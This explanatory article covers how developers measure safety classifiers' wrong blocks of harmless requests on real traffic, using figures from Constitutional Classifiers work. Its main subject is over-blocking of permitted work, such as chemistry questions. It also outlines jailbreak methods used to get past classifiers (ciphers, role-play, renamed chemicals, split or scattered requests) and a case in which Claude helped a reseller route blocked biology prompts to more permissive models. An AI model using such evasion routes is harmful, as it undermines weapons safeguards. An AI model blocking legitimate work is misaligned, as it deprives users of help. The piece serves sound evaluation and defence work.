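# Measuring how often AI safety classifiers block harmless requests on real user traffic, from one retraining round to the next

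## What safety classifiers block, and why wrong blocks are counted on real traffic

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, for prohibited content and triggers a block when the score is high enough. Developers run classifiers alongside the language model that writes the answers because training that model to refuse has not been enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The model alone refused 14 percent of them, and the figure rose above 95 percent when classifiers checked both the requests and the answers. Classifiers also block some users who asked for nothing prohibited, and how many depends on how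 the developer trains the classifier and what score it sets as the threshold for a block.

Written rules define what counts as prohibited. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. They list categories of prohibited and allowed content in ordinary language, and another model uses them to generate the examples that the classifier learns from. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but prohibiting recipes for mustard gas. The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with evading export and supplier checks. Its dozens of allowed entries range from the chemistry of baking to high-school laboratory procedure. They also include making a fake ID and hacking into a hospital,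 because this classifier covers only chemical weapons.

### One question, from request to block

Suppose someone asks why they should not keep bleach and an ammonia-based glass cleaner in the same cupboard, and what to do if the two have mixed. The constitution allows these questions because it lists the properties of household chemicals and their safe storage as permitted topics.

An input classifier reads only the request and any conversation before it. Sharma and colleagues use a language model as the classifier. They place the text inside a fixed set of instructions that ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. The score is the probability that the model gives to the "harmful" ending, and the classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.50 and the cleaning question scores 0.12, the request goes through (the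 scores in this example are invented).

Claude then starts to answer, and an output classifier reads only the answer as it is written. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier produces a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the text so far. The system cuts the answer off at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold, so one alarming sentence is enough to block a long, harmless explanation. In the example, the score peaks at 0.35, in the sentence that names the toxic gas the two cleaners give off. This is below the threshold, so the user sees the whole answer. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.30, the same classifier cuts the same answer off at that sentence. Lowering the threshold is called tightening the classifier.

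An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced it after attackers found ways to split the meaning between the two. For example, a request can set up a riddle or a private vocabulary in which dangerous chemicals have innocent names, so that the answer, read alone, seems to be about something else. In red teaming, where people attack a system on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses, the exchange classifier showed about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the older pair of input and output classifiers, but it used about 50 percent more computation. For the question about cleaners, the exchange classifier would score the sentence about toxic gas together with the words about the cupboard.

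### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Every decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the rules allow the content and whether the classifier blocks it. The table uses invented counts for 100,000 requests.

| | Rules prohibit the content | Rules allow the content |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 16 (true positives) | 300 (false positives) |
| Classifier lets through | 4 (false negatives) | 99,680 (true negatives) |

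The false-positive rate is the share of allowed requests that the classifier blocks, here 300 out of 99,980, or 0.30 percent. The flag rate is the share of all requests that it blocks, rightly or wrongly, here 316 out of 100,000, or 0.32 percent. The two rates are close because only 20 of the requests are prohibited. For the same reason, about 95 percent of the blocks are wrong, even though the classifier catches 16 of the 20 prohibited requests. The flag rate is much easier to measure because nobody has to judge which blocks were mistakes, but it changes with the share of requests that are prohibited. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were prohibited, the same classifier at the same threshold would flag about 1.1 percent of all requests, while its false-positive rate would still be 0.30 percent.

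Developers also report the refusal-rate increase, which is how many percentage points the classifiers add to the model's own refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points for their chemical-weapons classifiers, or roughly four more refusals per thousand conversations.

All of these figures depend on the rules as well as on the classifier. A false positive is a block on content that the written rules allow, so not every block that a reasonable user would resent counts as one. For example, Sharma and colleagues instruct their input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden content, because ciphers are a common way around output classifiers. Someone who tries to teach the model a home-made code for swapping birthday greetings will be blocked, and the developer will count that block as correct.

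### Why retraining tends to add wrong blocks

A retraining round is one cycle of attack testing, new training data, a new classifier and new thresholds. The testing may be public. In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a version of Claude protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days before four participants got Claude to answer all eight. One of them used what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a domain. The most effective methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

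The developer uses findings like these to build the next version. It adds to the constitution, generates new examples of prohibited and allowed content, and produces more by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trains a new classifier on all of these examples and chooses new thresholds, usually with an upper limit on wrong blocks. Sometimes it also changes the design, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they moved to the exchange classifier.

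An attack gets past a classifier by resembling something the classifier lets through. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the pieces of a prohibited request across an ordinary-looking codebase and had the model put them together. In earlier red teaming by Sharma and colleagues, people reworded a question about a plant toxin as a question about extracting protein. Developers add each such prompt to the training data with the label "harmful". A classifier that learns to catch these prompts will tend to give higher scores to oddly structured code and questions about protein extraction, which programmers and food chemists often send for harmless reasons. If the new classifier still scores an attack too low to block it, the developer can lower the threshold, but this raises the risk of a block for every user.

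Sharma and colleagues had a model automatically generate attacks, along with harmless counterparts to serve as examples of allowed content. They left this material out of the training data for their chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the prohibited categories that they made the data noisier.

Retraining can also make a classifier block fewer harmless requests. A round can add allowed categories that the previous version blocked too often, which reduced false positives in preliminary experiments by the same group. A larger classifier may separate cases that a smaller one confuses. The net effect of a round is hard to predict, so a developer has to measure again after each one.

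### What curated test sets leave out

It is convenient to test a classifier on a public set of harmless prompts. The largest of the early sets is *OR-Bench*, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built to test how often language models refuse things they should answer. They had a lightly restricted model write 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, including violence, privacy, hate and self-harm, and then rewrite each one into five prompts that sound dangerous but are safe to answer. Three other models voted on the results, which left about 80,000 prompts. A typical one asks for legitimate ways to protect one's assets from being discovered. The benchmark also has a harder subset of about 1,000 safe prompts that several of the leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

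Refusal rates on OR-Bench are far higher than those users meet in a working product. Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent of the full set, but people using it for ordinary work did not have three in four requests refused. Cui and colleagues built the set from borderline cases because prompts sampled at random from natural sources produce very few refusals, and the hard subset includes only prompts that models had already refused. A refusal rate measured on OR-Bench therefore describes behaviour near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, where little real traffic lies.

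The OR-Bench prompts also have the wrong form, because each is a single question of about a sentence. When Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 inputs from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, to estimate how much computing was needed, the inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens, the length of one or more short book chapters. A few huge inputs may account for much of that average, but a classifier in use still has to read pasted reports, source code and long conversations. Any of these may contain a passage that raises the score, and one-line questions can't be used to measure how often that happens. OR-Bench also leaves out system prompts, the standing instructions that a business puts before its users' messages. Cui and colleagues tested models without them to keep the comparison fair, but in a side experiment GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 55 percent more of the harmless prompts when a system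 prompt asked for helpful and safe behaviour.

Even a set with realistic prompts of every kind would lack the weights. The rate that users meet is an average over kinds of request:

overall rate = (share of kind 1 × block rate on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × block rate on kind 2) + …

A curated test set can measure how often a classifier blocks each kind of harmless request, but its makers choose the share of each kind. OR-Bench, for example, was built with ten categories of nearly equal size. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on chemistry questions from two exam collections. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26 percent of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. A test set with equal parts of each would give a false-positive rate of nearly 14 percent, while one with a single GPQA question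 in every hundred would give 1.7 percent. Both rates would be correct for their mixtures, and the developer can learn which mixture its users send only by sampling the product's own traffic.

A smaller problem is that some labels may be wrong: Cui and colleagues estimate that around 1.8 percent of the prompts that pass their vote may be toxic. This matters little when models differ by tens of percentage points, but it would obscure the rate of wrong blocks for a classifier that covers the same categories and wrongly blocks a few requests in a thousand.

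Public collections of real conversations come closer to production traffic, the requests that real users send to a deployed product. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to have their chats published. It holds about 1.04 million conversations in 68 languages, from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. About 41 percent of them have more than one turn, and the average user prompt has about 296 tokens. Researchers use WildChat as a stand-in for production traffic, and it is a far better one than OR-Bench, but all of its conversations come from one free, anonymous website. In a sample of English conversations, 62 percent were requests for creative writing or similar assistance, and under 7 percent were about coding. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people with something to hide, and more than 10 percent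 of user messages were marked as toxic by at least one of two automatic detectors.

The rate of wrong blocks would be different on another public collection. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing such logs, shows a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a comparable set. A chemical-weapons classifier would presumably wrongly block more requests in the second. Newer data does not resolve this. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, discards everything from September 2024 onward because of huge spikes in activity that did not look like conversation.

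Curated sets are still worth running, for reasons largely unrelated to the overall rate. Their prompts stay the same, so two versions of a classifier, or two developers' models, can be compared on an identical test. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, three successive releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57, 38 and 13 percent of prompts, but the improvement had a downside, since the last release refused only 62 percent of the toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues also ran several published jailbreak defences through the same test and found that most of them increased safety but also refused more harmless prompts, which the usual measure of a defence's success leaves out. Such comparisons become less useful over time. Newer models answer nearly all of XSTest, an older set of 250 hand-written prompts.

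They are also useful for finding particular errors. A random sample of live conversations may contain too few advanced chemistry questions to show that a classifier fails on them, whereas the GPQA questions exposed the weakness at once. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that kept false positives on WildChat and OR-Bench within set limits, checked chemistry separately, and used a random sample of Claude.ai conversations to measure the refusal-rate increase they reported for deployment.

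## Sampling live traffic and calculating the refusal rate

To measure refusals on real traffic, a developer can run the classifiers over a random sample of stored conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did. The developer can also run a new classifier on live traffic and record its decisions without acting on them, which is called shadow deployment. Both methods produce a small percentage, and its meaning depends on what the developer counted and how many blocks it is based on.

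### Scoring a stored sample

The developer picks a product and a period, then draws conversations at random from the logs, so that each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as users send it. Sharma and colleagues drew 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from users on the free and paid Pro plans.

Each request then needs an answer for the output or exchange classifier to evaluate. The developer can take the answer from the log or have the model that the classifier will guard generate a new one. OpenAI generates new replies to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, picked user messages at random from ChatGPT logs, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A developer could run a new safety classifier on replies generated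 this way.

Randomly sampling messages gives long conversations more weight than randomly sampling conversations does, since the latter counts a single question as much as an afternoon of work. If a classifier blocks more often late in long conversations, sampling messages will produce a higher refusal rate.

Finally, the developer runs the classifiers over the requests and answers and counts the blocks. It can keep the sample and score it again after the next retraining round to compare the old and new versions on the same conversations. Scoring takes more work with newer designs. The first stage of the latest system from Cunningham and colleagues is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of the text. Text logs don't contain those activations, so the developer has to run every conversation through the guarded model again.

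### Counting refusals over the model's own

The refusal-rate increase counts only blocks on requests that Claude would otherwise have answered, because blocking a request it would have refused anyway makes little or no difference to the user. Sharma and colleagues describe the calculation most fully for a set of chemistry questions. They had Claude pick out the WildChat conversations about chemistry and sampled 1,000 of them, half with one turn and half with several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet by itself refused 36 conversations (3.6 percent), and the classifiers blocked about 34 more (3.4 percent) that it would have answered. The classifiers therefore accounted for about half of the roughly 70 refusals.

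The flag rate on the same conversations could be higher, because classifiers may also flag requests that the model refuses. If they had flagged 20 (an invented number) of those 36 requests, the flag rate would be 5.4 percent, while the increase would still be 3.4 points.

To calculate how much the classifiers increase the refusal rate, the developer has to know which requests the model would have refused without them. It can find out from a stored sample or a shadow deployment, because in both cases the model answers as usual. Once an input classifier starts blocking requests, the model no longer answers the blocked ones, so the developer can't see which of them it would have refused.

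The increase in the refusal rate also includes correct blocks, where a sampled user asks for prohibited content that the model would otherwise have supplied. Separating these from wrong blocks requires judging each blocked request.

### Running the classifier in the shadow

In a shadow deployment, the live product sends each request and answer to the new classifier as well as to any classifier already in use. Only the old classifier can block anything. The developer records the new classifier's scores for some days or weeks, then divides the number of exchanges that scored above the intended threshold by the total number of exchanges. It can also use the recorded scores to calculate the rate at other thresholds.

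Cunningham and colleagues ran their latest system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system is a cascade in which a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The paper does not report a margin of error for the 0.05 percent figure or the number of exchanges it is based on.

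Anthropic's descriptions of the measurement are not entirely consistent. The paper's main text describes a month of shadow deployment, in which the system ran on live traffic without blocking requests, but an appendix says the production refusal rates for all the paper's systems come from the first week after deployment. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, refers to a month of deployment. It also calls 0.05 percent the refusal rate on harmless queries, though the paper defines the figure as the share of all queries refused. Whether the system was actually blocking matters because users respond to blocks.

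The main advantage of a shadow deployment is that the developer can find errors before they affect users. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a small example from a tool that checks an AI agent's output. On the tool's first shadow run, a rule against repeated boilerplate raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The alarm would have come back every day. The developers corrected the rule within the day, and the tool then ran for 26 days without an alarm. The tool is not a safety classifier and handled very little traffic, but a safety classifier could easily fail in a similar way. For example, a classifier that reacted to a sentence in a popular app's system prompt might block every request to that app.

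### Missing traffic, retries and a changing mix of users

A stored sample contains only what the developer is allowed to keep and use. Williams and colleagues used conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats and all traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, and the API, which other companies use to build on the models. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. They note that their estimates apply best to the remaining traffic.

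The Claude.ai sample has a similar gap, since it covers free and Pro users but not companies that use Claude through the API. Those companies probably include laboratories and chemical manufacturers, whose harmless requests come closest to the prohibited categories. If so, the sample understates the refusal rate across all of Anthropic's products.

A shadow deployment can include traffic that the developer doesn't retain, as long as customer agreements allow the developer to run the classifier and record a score. However, without the text of the request, nobody can check later whether a flag was right.

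Neither method shows what users do after a block, because the classifier under test hasn't blocked anyone. Suppose a classifier would wrongly block 5 out of 10,000 exchanges, or 0.05 percent. Once it goes live, each of the five users rewords the question and tries twice more, and the classifier blocks every attempt. The live system then records 15 blocks in 10,010 exchanges, or 0.15 percent, for the same five questions. Other users will give up after one block or take their work to a competitor, and these losses don't appear in a refusal rate.

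A shadow deployment can also overcount refusals. The conversation continues after a flag, whereas a real block might have ended it. Because an exchange classifier reads the earlier turns along with each new answer, it may flag the next ten exchanges for the same reason as the first.

The mix of users also changes over time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to keep safety classifiers accurate after release, lists shifting traffic as one of the two main ways they fail. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system over a period that included the end-of-year holidays, when students and laboratory staff may well have asked fewer questions about chemistry and biology.

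Williams and colleagues offer some evidence on the size of such shifts, though they measured misbehaviour by the model rather than blocks by a classifier. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and deceiving the user about tool use. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this, but the authors suspect that they should have used only the most recent logs instead of a long window. Forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs missed the true rate by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from the older WildChat conversations.

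### The 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai

The 0.38-percentage-point increase that Sharma and colleagues reported equals 19 of the 5,000 conversations. Another random sample of the same size would have contained a few more or fewer, and a confidence interval gives a range for the true rate that accounts for this chance variation.

Counts of rare, independent events are usually given an exact Poisson interval. For a count of 19, the 95 percent limits are 11.4 and 29.7. The lower limit is the average at which a sample would contain 19 or more events 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which it would contain 19 or fewer 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing the limits by 5,000 gives an increase of about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points (own calculation), or roughly two to six extra refusals per thousand conversations.

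This interval assumes that Sharma and colleagues scored the same conversations and answers with and without classifiers, as they did for the chemistry questions. In that design the classifiers can only add refusals, so even one added block would show that the true increase is above zero, leaving only its size uncertain.

Anthropic's plain-language account nevertheless describes the increase as not statistically significant. The likely explanation lies in the test. Anthropic calculated error bars from the binomial standard error of each refusal rate separately, one for Claude alone and one for Claude with classifiers. Comparing the two rates on this basis treats them as if they came from two different groups of 5,000 conversations. One group might then contain more requests that Claude refuses anyway, purely by chance, and the test has to allow for that. The standard error of the difference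 is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of conversations in each group.

For example, suppose that Claude alone refuses 1 percent of conversations (an invented figure). That makes 50 refusals without classifiers and 69 with them. The difference is still 0.38 points, but its 95 percent interval now runs from about −0.05 to 0.81, which includes zero. By the same formula, the result stops being significant once Claude's own refusal rate exceeds about 0.8 percent. If Anthropic only checked whether the two error bars overlapped, the result would stop being significant at about 0.3 percent (own calculations).

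Most of the uncertainty in this test comes from refusals unrelated to the classifiers, which cancel out when the same conversations are compared with and without the classifiers. The lack of statistical significance is therefore poor evidence that the classifiers add no refusals. However, the model may have written fresh answers for each condition. Some conversations could then have changed from refused to answered by chance, so 19 would be a net figure and the true interval would be wider than 0.23 to 0.59.

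### How many exchanges it takes to compare two versions

The precision of a low rate depends almost entirely on the number of blocks in the sample. As a rule of thumb, the margin of error as a share of the estimate is 1.96 divided by the square root of that number, or about 45 percent with 19 blocks and 20 percent with 100. A sample with no blocks can be especially misleading. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a test in which a detector flagged none of 150 harmless queries, and rightly gives a 95 percent interval with an upper limit of 2.5 percent, which is fifty times the rate that Anthropic reported for its latest system.

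It takes far more data to tell two low rates apart. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of their cascade refused 0.036 percent of production traffic and the final version 0.050 percent. In 5,000 exchanges, either version would produce only about two blocks. The standard formula for the number of exchanges needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

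The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, at 80 percent. With rates of 0.036 and 0.050 percent, n is about 340,000 exchanges per group, with around 120 blocks in one group and 170 in the other (own calculation). A large developer can sample this many exchanges. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations for their forecasts.

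The formula assumes that exchanges are independent, but blocks on real traffic are concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist whose work resembles a prohibited topic may be blocked every day, while most users never are. In their red-teaming programme, Cunningham and colleagues counted a user's queries only if more than 5 percent of them were refused, to separate serious attackers from people using the free access for other purposes. That threshold is a hundred times the 0.05 percent refusal rate on production traffic. Even a few users with refusal rates that high can noticeably shift a sample's result.

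Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of exchanges per user, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two exchanges from the same user. With 20 exchanges per user and a correlation of 0.1 (both invented), the design effect is 2.9, which raises the required sample from 340,000 exchanges per group to about a million. The developer can avoid the problem by drawing one exchange per user, but then a person who asks one question a month counts as much as one who works with the model all day. Alternatively, the developer can keep all the exchanges and calculate the interval by resampling whole users. Clustering probably matters little for the 0.38-point figure, because 5,000 random conversations from a large product will seldom include the same person twice.

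Scoring both versions on the same exchanges requires a much smaller sample, because only the exchanges on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the new version blocks everything the old one blocks, plus another 0.014 percent of traffic, fewer than 60,000 exchanges are enough for the same significance and power (own calculation). Real versions disagree in both directions, which raises the number needed. Running both versions in shadow mode at the same time has the same advantage.

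Testing both versions on the same exchanges also removes differences between groups of users. In the comparison above, the earlier cascade guarded Claude Opus 4 and the final version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people may use these models for different work. Even with millions of exchanges in each group, the developer couldn't tell how much of the gap between 0.036 and 0.050 percent came from the classifiers and how much from the users.

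### Exchanges, conversations and sessions

Published rates use different units. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, and Williams and colleagues count the model's replies. A rate per exchange, meaning one request and its answer, always looks lower than the rate of sessions in which something goes wrong. If blocks are independent and the classifier blocks a share r of exchanges, the chance of at least one block in a session of n exchanges is

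1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If blocks are independent and occur at a rate of 0.05 percent per exchange, about 4.9 percent of sessions with 100 exchanges contain at least one block. This share is lower if blocks cluster, because the same number of blocks then falls on fewer sessions. The table compares independent blocks with a case in which every affected session has exactly four blocks (own calculations).

| Exchanges per session | Sessions with a block, if blocks are independent | Sessions with a block, if each affected session has four |
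|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| 500 | 22% | 6.3% |

Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as searching files or running code. If the classifier checks every step and the developer counts each step as an exchange, a rate of 0.05 percent may interrupt a substantial share of these tasks, and one block in the middle can spoil hours of work. To learn how much this affects users, a developer should measure the share of interrupted tasks directly, because the formula is valid only if blocks occur independently of one another, and they probably don't.

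The choice of unit also affects comparisons between systems. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as a drop of 87 percent. The older figure is an increase over the model's own refusals in a sample of conversations, while the newer one is a flag rate per query. If the conversations in the 2025 sample averaged five exchanges, and a block anywhere in a conversation counted, the 0.38-point increase would be about 0.076 points per exchange. The drop to 0.05 would then be about a third (own calculation, with an invented average length).

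## Deciding which blocked requests were harmless

Counting blocked requests gives a flag rate, but calculating a false-positive rate also requires someone to decide which of those requests the written rules allow. The difference this makes depends on the base rate, which is the share of traffic that the rules prohibit.

### When the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate

The table compares two invented cases. In one, a classifier reads a million exchanges from general traffic. In the other, it reads 10,000 exchanges from a product whose users often work on a sensitive subject, such as toxicology.

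| | General traffic | Sensitive subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful exchanges | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 9 | 95 |
| All flags | 500 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 491 | 55 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 98% | 37% |
| Flag rate | 0.050% | 1.5% |
| False-positive rate | 0.049% | 0.56% |

In general traffic, the developer could skip the labelling and report the flag rate as the false-positive rate with almost no error. On the sensitive subject, the flag rate is nearly three times the false-positive rate, so a developer that treated every flag as a mistake might loosen a classifier that was working fairly well.

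The two rates are related as follows:

flag rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags) and f is the false-positive rate. The flag rate is a weighted average of d and f, so it is at least f whenever the classifier flags a larger share of harmful exchanges than of harmless ones. Any classifier worth running does this, so its flag rate is an upper bound on its false-positive rate.

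This helps interpret the 0.05 percent flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured in their shadow deployment. They refer to an improved false-positive rate in their conclusion, but they don't report labelling the flagged queries, so the number of real attacks among them is unknown. Even so, the classifier wrongly flagged at most about 0.05 percent of harmless queries on that traffic.

The bound also applies only to the average user. In an earlier experiment, Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, and the linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others did. Scientists would notice this difference, even though the classifiers all had the same overall refusal rate.

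The share of wrong flags matters most when the developer acts on them, for example by sending them to a moderator or suspending accounts. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users. The test used synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. The service's social-engineering detector looks for attempts to manipulate people into giving up money or access, and 95.7 percent of its flags on English messages were correct. If only 1 percent of messages were harmful and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 18 percent of its flags would be correct (own calculation). Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound for that share, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3 percent.

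A software company commissioned the study, and Tuzhykov was the only human reviewer. The drop follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on either fact.

### Expert review

Experts, a second model or the users can label the flags. Experts are the obvious choice for chemistry and biology. In principle, they only have to judge whether the written rules allow the content, regardless of the user's intent, but intent is hard to ignore.

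Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which the company's biological classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would study mutations that make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was more concerned because a military research institute would do the work, but the company does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the requests were harmless.

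A labelling scheme needs a rule for cases that reviewers can't decide. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Anthropic says it erred on the side of caution in all its biology cases. A reviewer who does the same when labelling blocked requests will count doubtful ones as correct blocks, which lowers the measured false-positive rate. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a check of a security scanner for software that connects AI models to outside tools, did the opposite and counted undecidable cases as false positives.

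Developers could publish the result under both rules. Suppose reviewers are sure that 85 of the 150 flags on the sensitive subject are harmful and 45 are harmless, but can't decide on the other 20. The false-positive rate is then about 0.46 percent if the doubtful flags count as harmful and 0.66 percent if they count as harmless.

The scanner's results also suggest where labelling will be hardest. Overall, 56 percent of its flags were right. The share was 79 to 93 percent for problems with a fixed textual pattern, but 17 to 24 percent where the danger depended on how a program later used a value. Blocks on dual-use science (research that can serve both medicine and weapons) look more like the second group, because the harm depends on what the user does with the answer.

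Reviewers may be more inclined to find harm if they know the classifier flagged every case they see. The developer can reduce this bias by mixing in unflagged cases and hiding the classifier's decisions.

Reviewing flagged cases also doesn't show what the classifier missed. The scanner's evaluators inspected 120 unflagged files and found real problems in two, but still couldn't estimate what share of all problems it catches. Making that estimate is much harder for a safety classifier on general traffic. In the first invented case, only one of the 999,500 unflagged exchanges is harmful, and a random sample of 10,000 would include it about 1 percent of the time. One miss hardly changes the false-positive rate, but without an estimate of misses, the developer can't tell whether a new version that blocks fewer harmless requests also lets more harmful ones through.

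### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates messages that carry out a harmful aim alone from messages that do so only in combination. Anthropic found both weapons developers and buyers sending the second kind. A group in Yemen spread its work on rocket guidance software over many sessions, so that no single session revealed its purpose. A buyer in Russia, probably working for the defence industry, asked for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each of them mundane.

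Before labelling starts, the developer has to decide whether reviewers judge an exchange, a conversation or an account, because the choice can change the label. A reviewer who sees only one flagged price enquiry will call it a false positive, while someone who has read the account's whole history may call it a correct block, and both can be right. If the classifier processes only the conversation but reviewers read the whole account, their labels can depend on information the classifier didn't have.

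### A second model as grader

A language model can label every flag in a large sample cheaply, but it makes errors. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, people labelled 500 responses without seeing a language model's labels. The model labelled 43 of the 314 safe responses unsafe and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. It tended to judge responses by their topic rather than their content.

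With the same error rates, a grader would label about 67 of the 491 wrong flags in the general-traffic case as harmful. The developer would then count about 76 correct flags instead of 9. The false-positive rate would be only slightly too low, at 0.042 instead of 0.049 percent, but attacks would appear eight times as common as they were (own calculations).

If people have labelled part of the sample, the developer can correct for this:

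true share harmful = (share graded harmful − e) / (s − e)

Here e is the share of harmless cases that the grader wrongly calls harmful, and s is the share of harmful cases that it correctly calls harmful. In the example, e is 0.137, s is 0.984 and the grader calls 15.2 percent of the flags harmful, which gives a true share of 1.8 percent, or 9 flags. The correction works only if e and s come from material similar to the flags. Error rates from ordinary conversations will probably be too low, because flags are exchanges that one model has already marked as suspicious.

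The problem may be worse if the grader and the classifier are built from the same model, since they may make the same mistakes. For a similar reason, Tuzhykov checked the synthetic messages with a model from a different family than the models that wrote them.

Borderline answers are the hardest to label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses, chosen to include many on which automatic graders disagreed, and judged only 132 to be clearly safe or clearly harmful. Even among these clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human labels on only 103, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 102.

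The result also depends heavily on how strictly the grader defines harm. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) reread 40 answers that an automatic grader had marked as successful attacks and found that only 3 contained harmful help that someone could act on.

Graders can also distort the refusal-rate increase by misjudging whether the model itself refused. Human reviewers for *The Alignment Veto* (2025) read 500 responses that a grader had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2 percent of them. These errors were concentrated in models that give long, hedged answers. If a grader mistakes a hedged answer for a refusal, the developer does not count a block on that answer, so the measured increase is too low.

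Some labels that come with a test set may be wrong, as with OR-Bench. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes rereading 8 of 143 apparent false positives from an attack detector. One prompt labelled harmless was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, so the detector was right to flag it. Eight cases are too few to estimate how common such labelling errors are.

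### User reports and appeals

Users who appeal a block can supply context that reviewers lack, such as the purpose of an experiment. Appeals help developers find errors, but they are a poor basis for estimating the error rate because most users who give up after a block never appeal. If a developer blocks 500 requests and upholds 20 appeals, it knows that at least 20 blocks were wrong but little about the other 480. A shadow deployment produces no appeals because it doesn't block any requests.

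Complaints that a classifier is too strict can also come from people the rules are meant to stop, even when the complaints are sincere. The chikungunya application came through a reseller that gave researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The reseller saw virologists as customers who were sensitive to blocks, and it built a system that sent their biology prompts to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the reseller described the work as reducing over-refusal.

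### Misread rules and broad rules

Suppose the rules prohibit help with making any virus more transmissible. A nurse asks how flu spreads in a hospital ward, and the classifier blocks the question. The classifier has misapplied the rules, which allow this question. A vaccine researcher asks which mutations would help a flu strain spread, so as to watch for them in the wild, and the classifier blocks that question too. This time it has applied the rules correctly, but the rules prohibit legitimate work.

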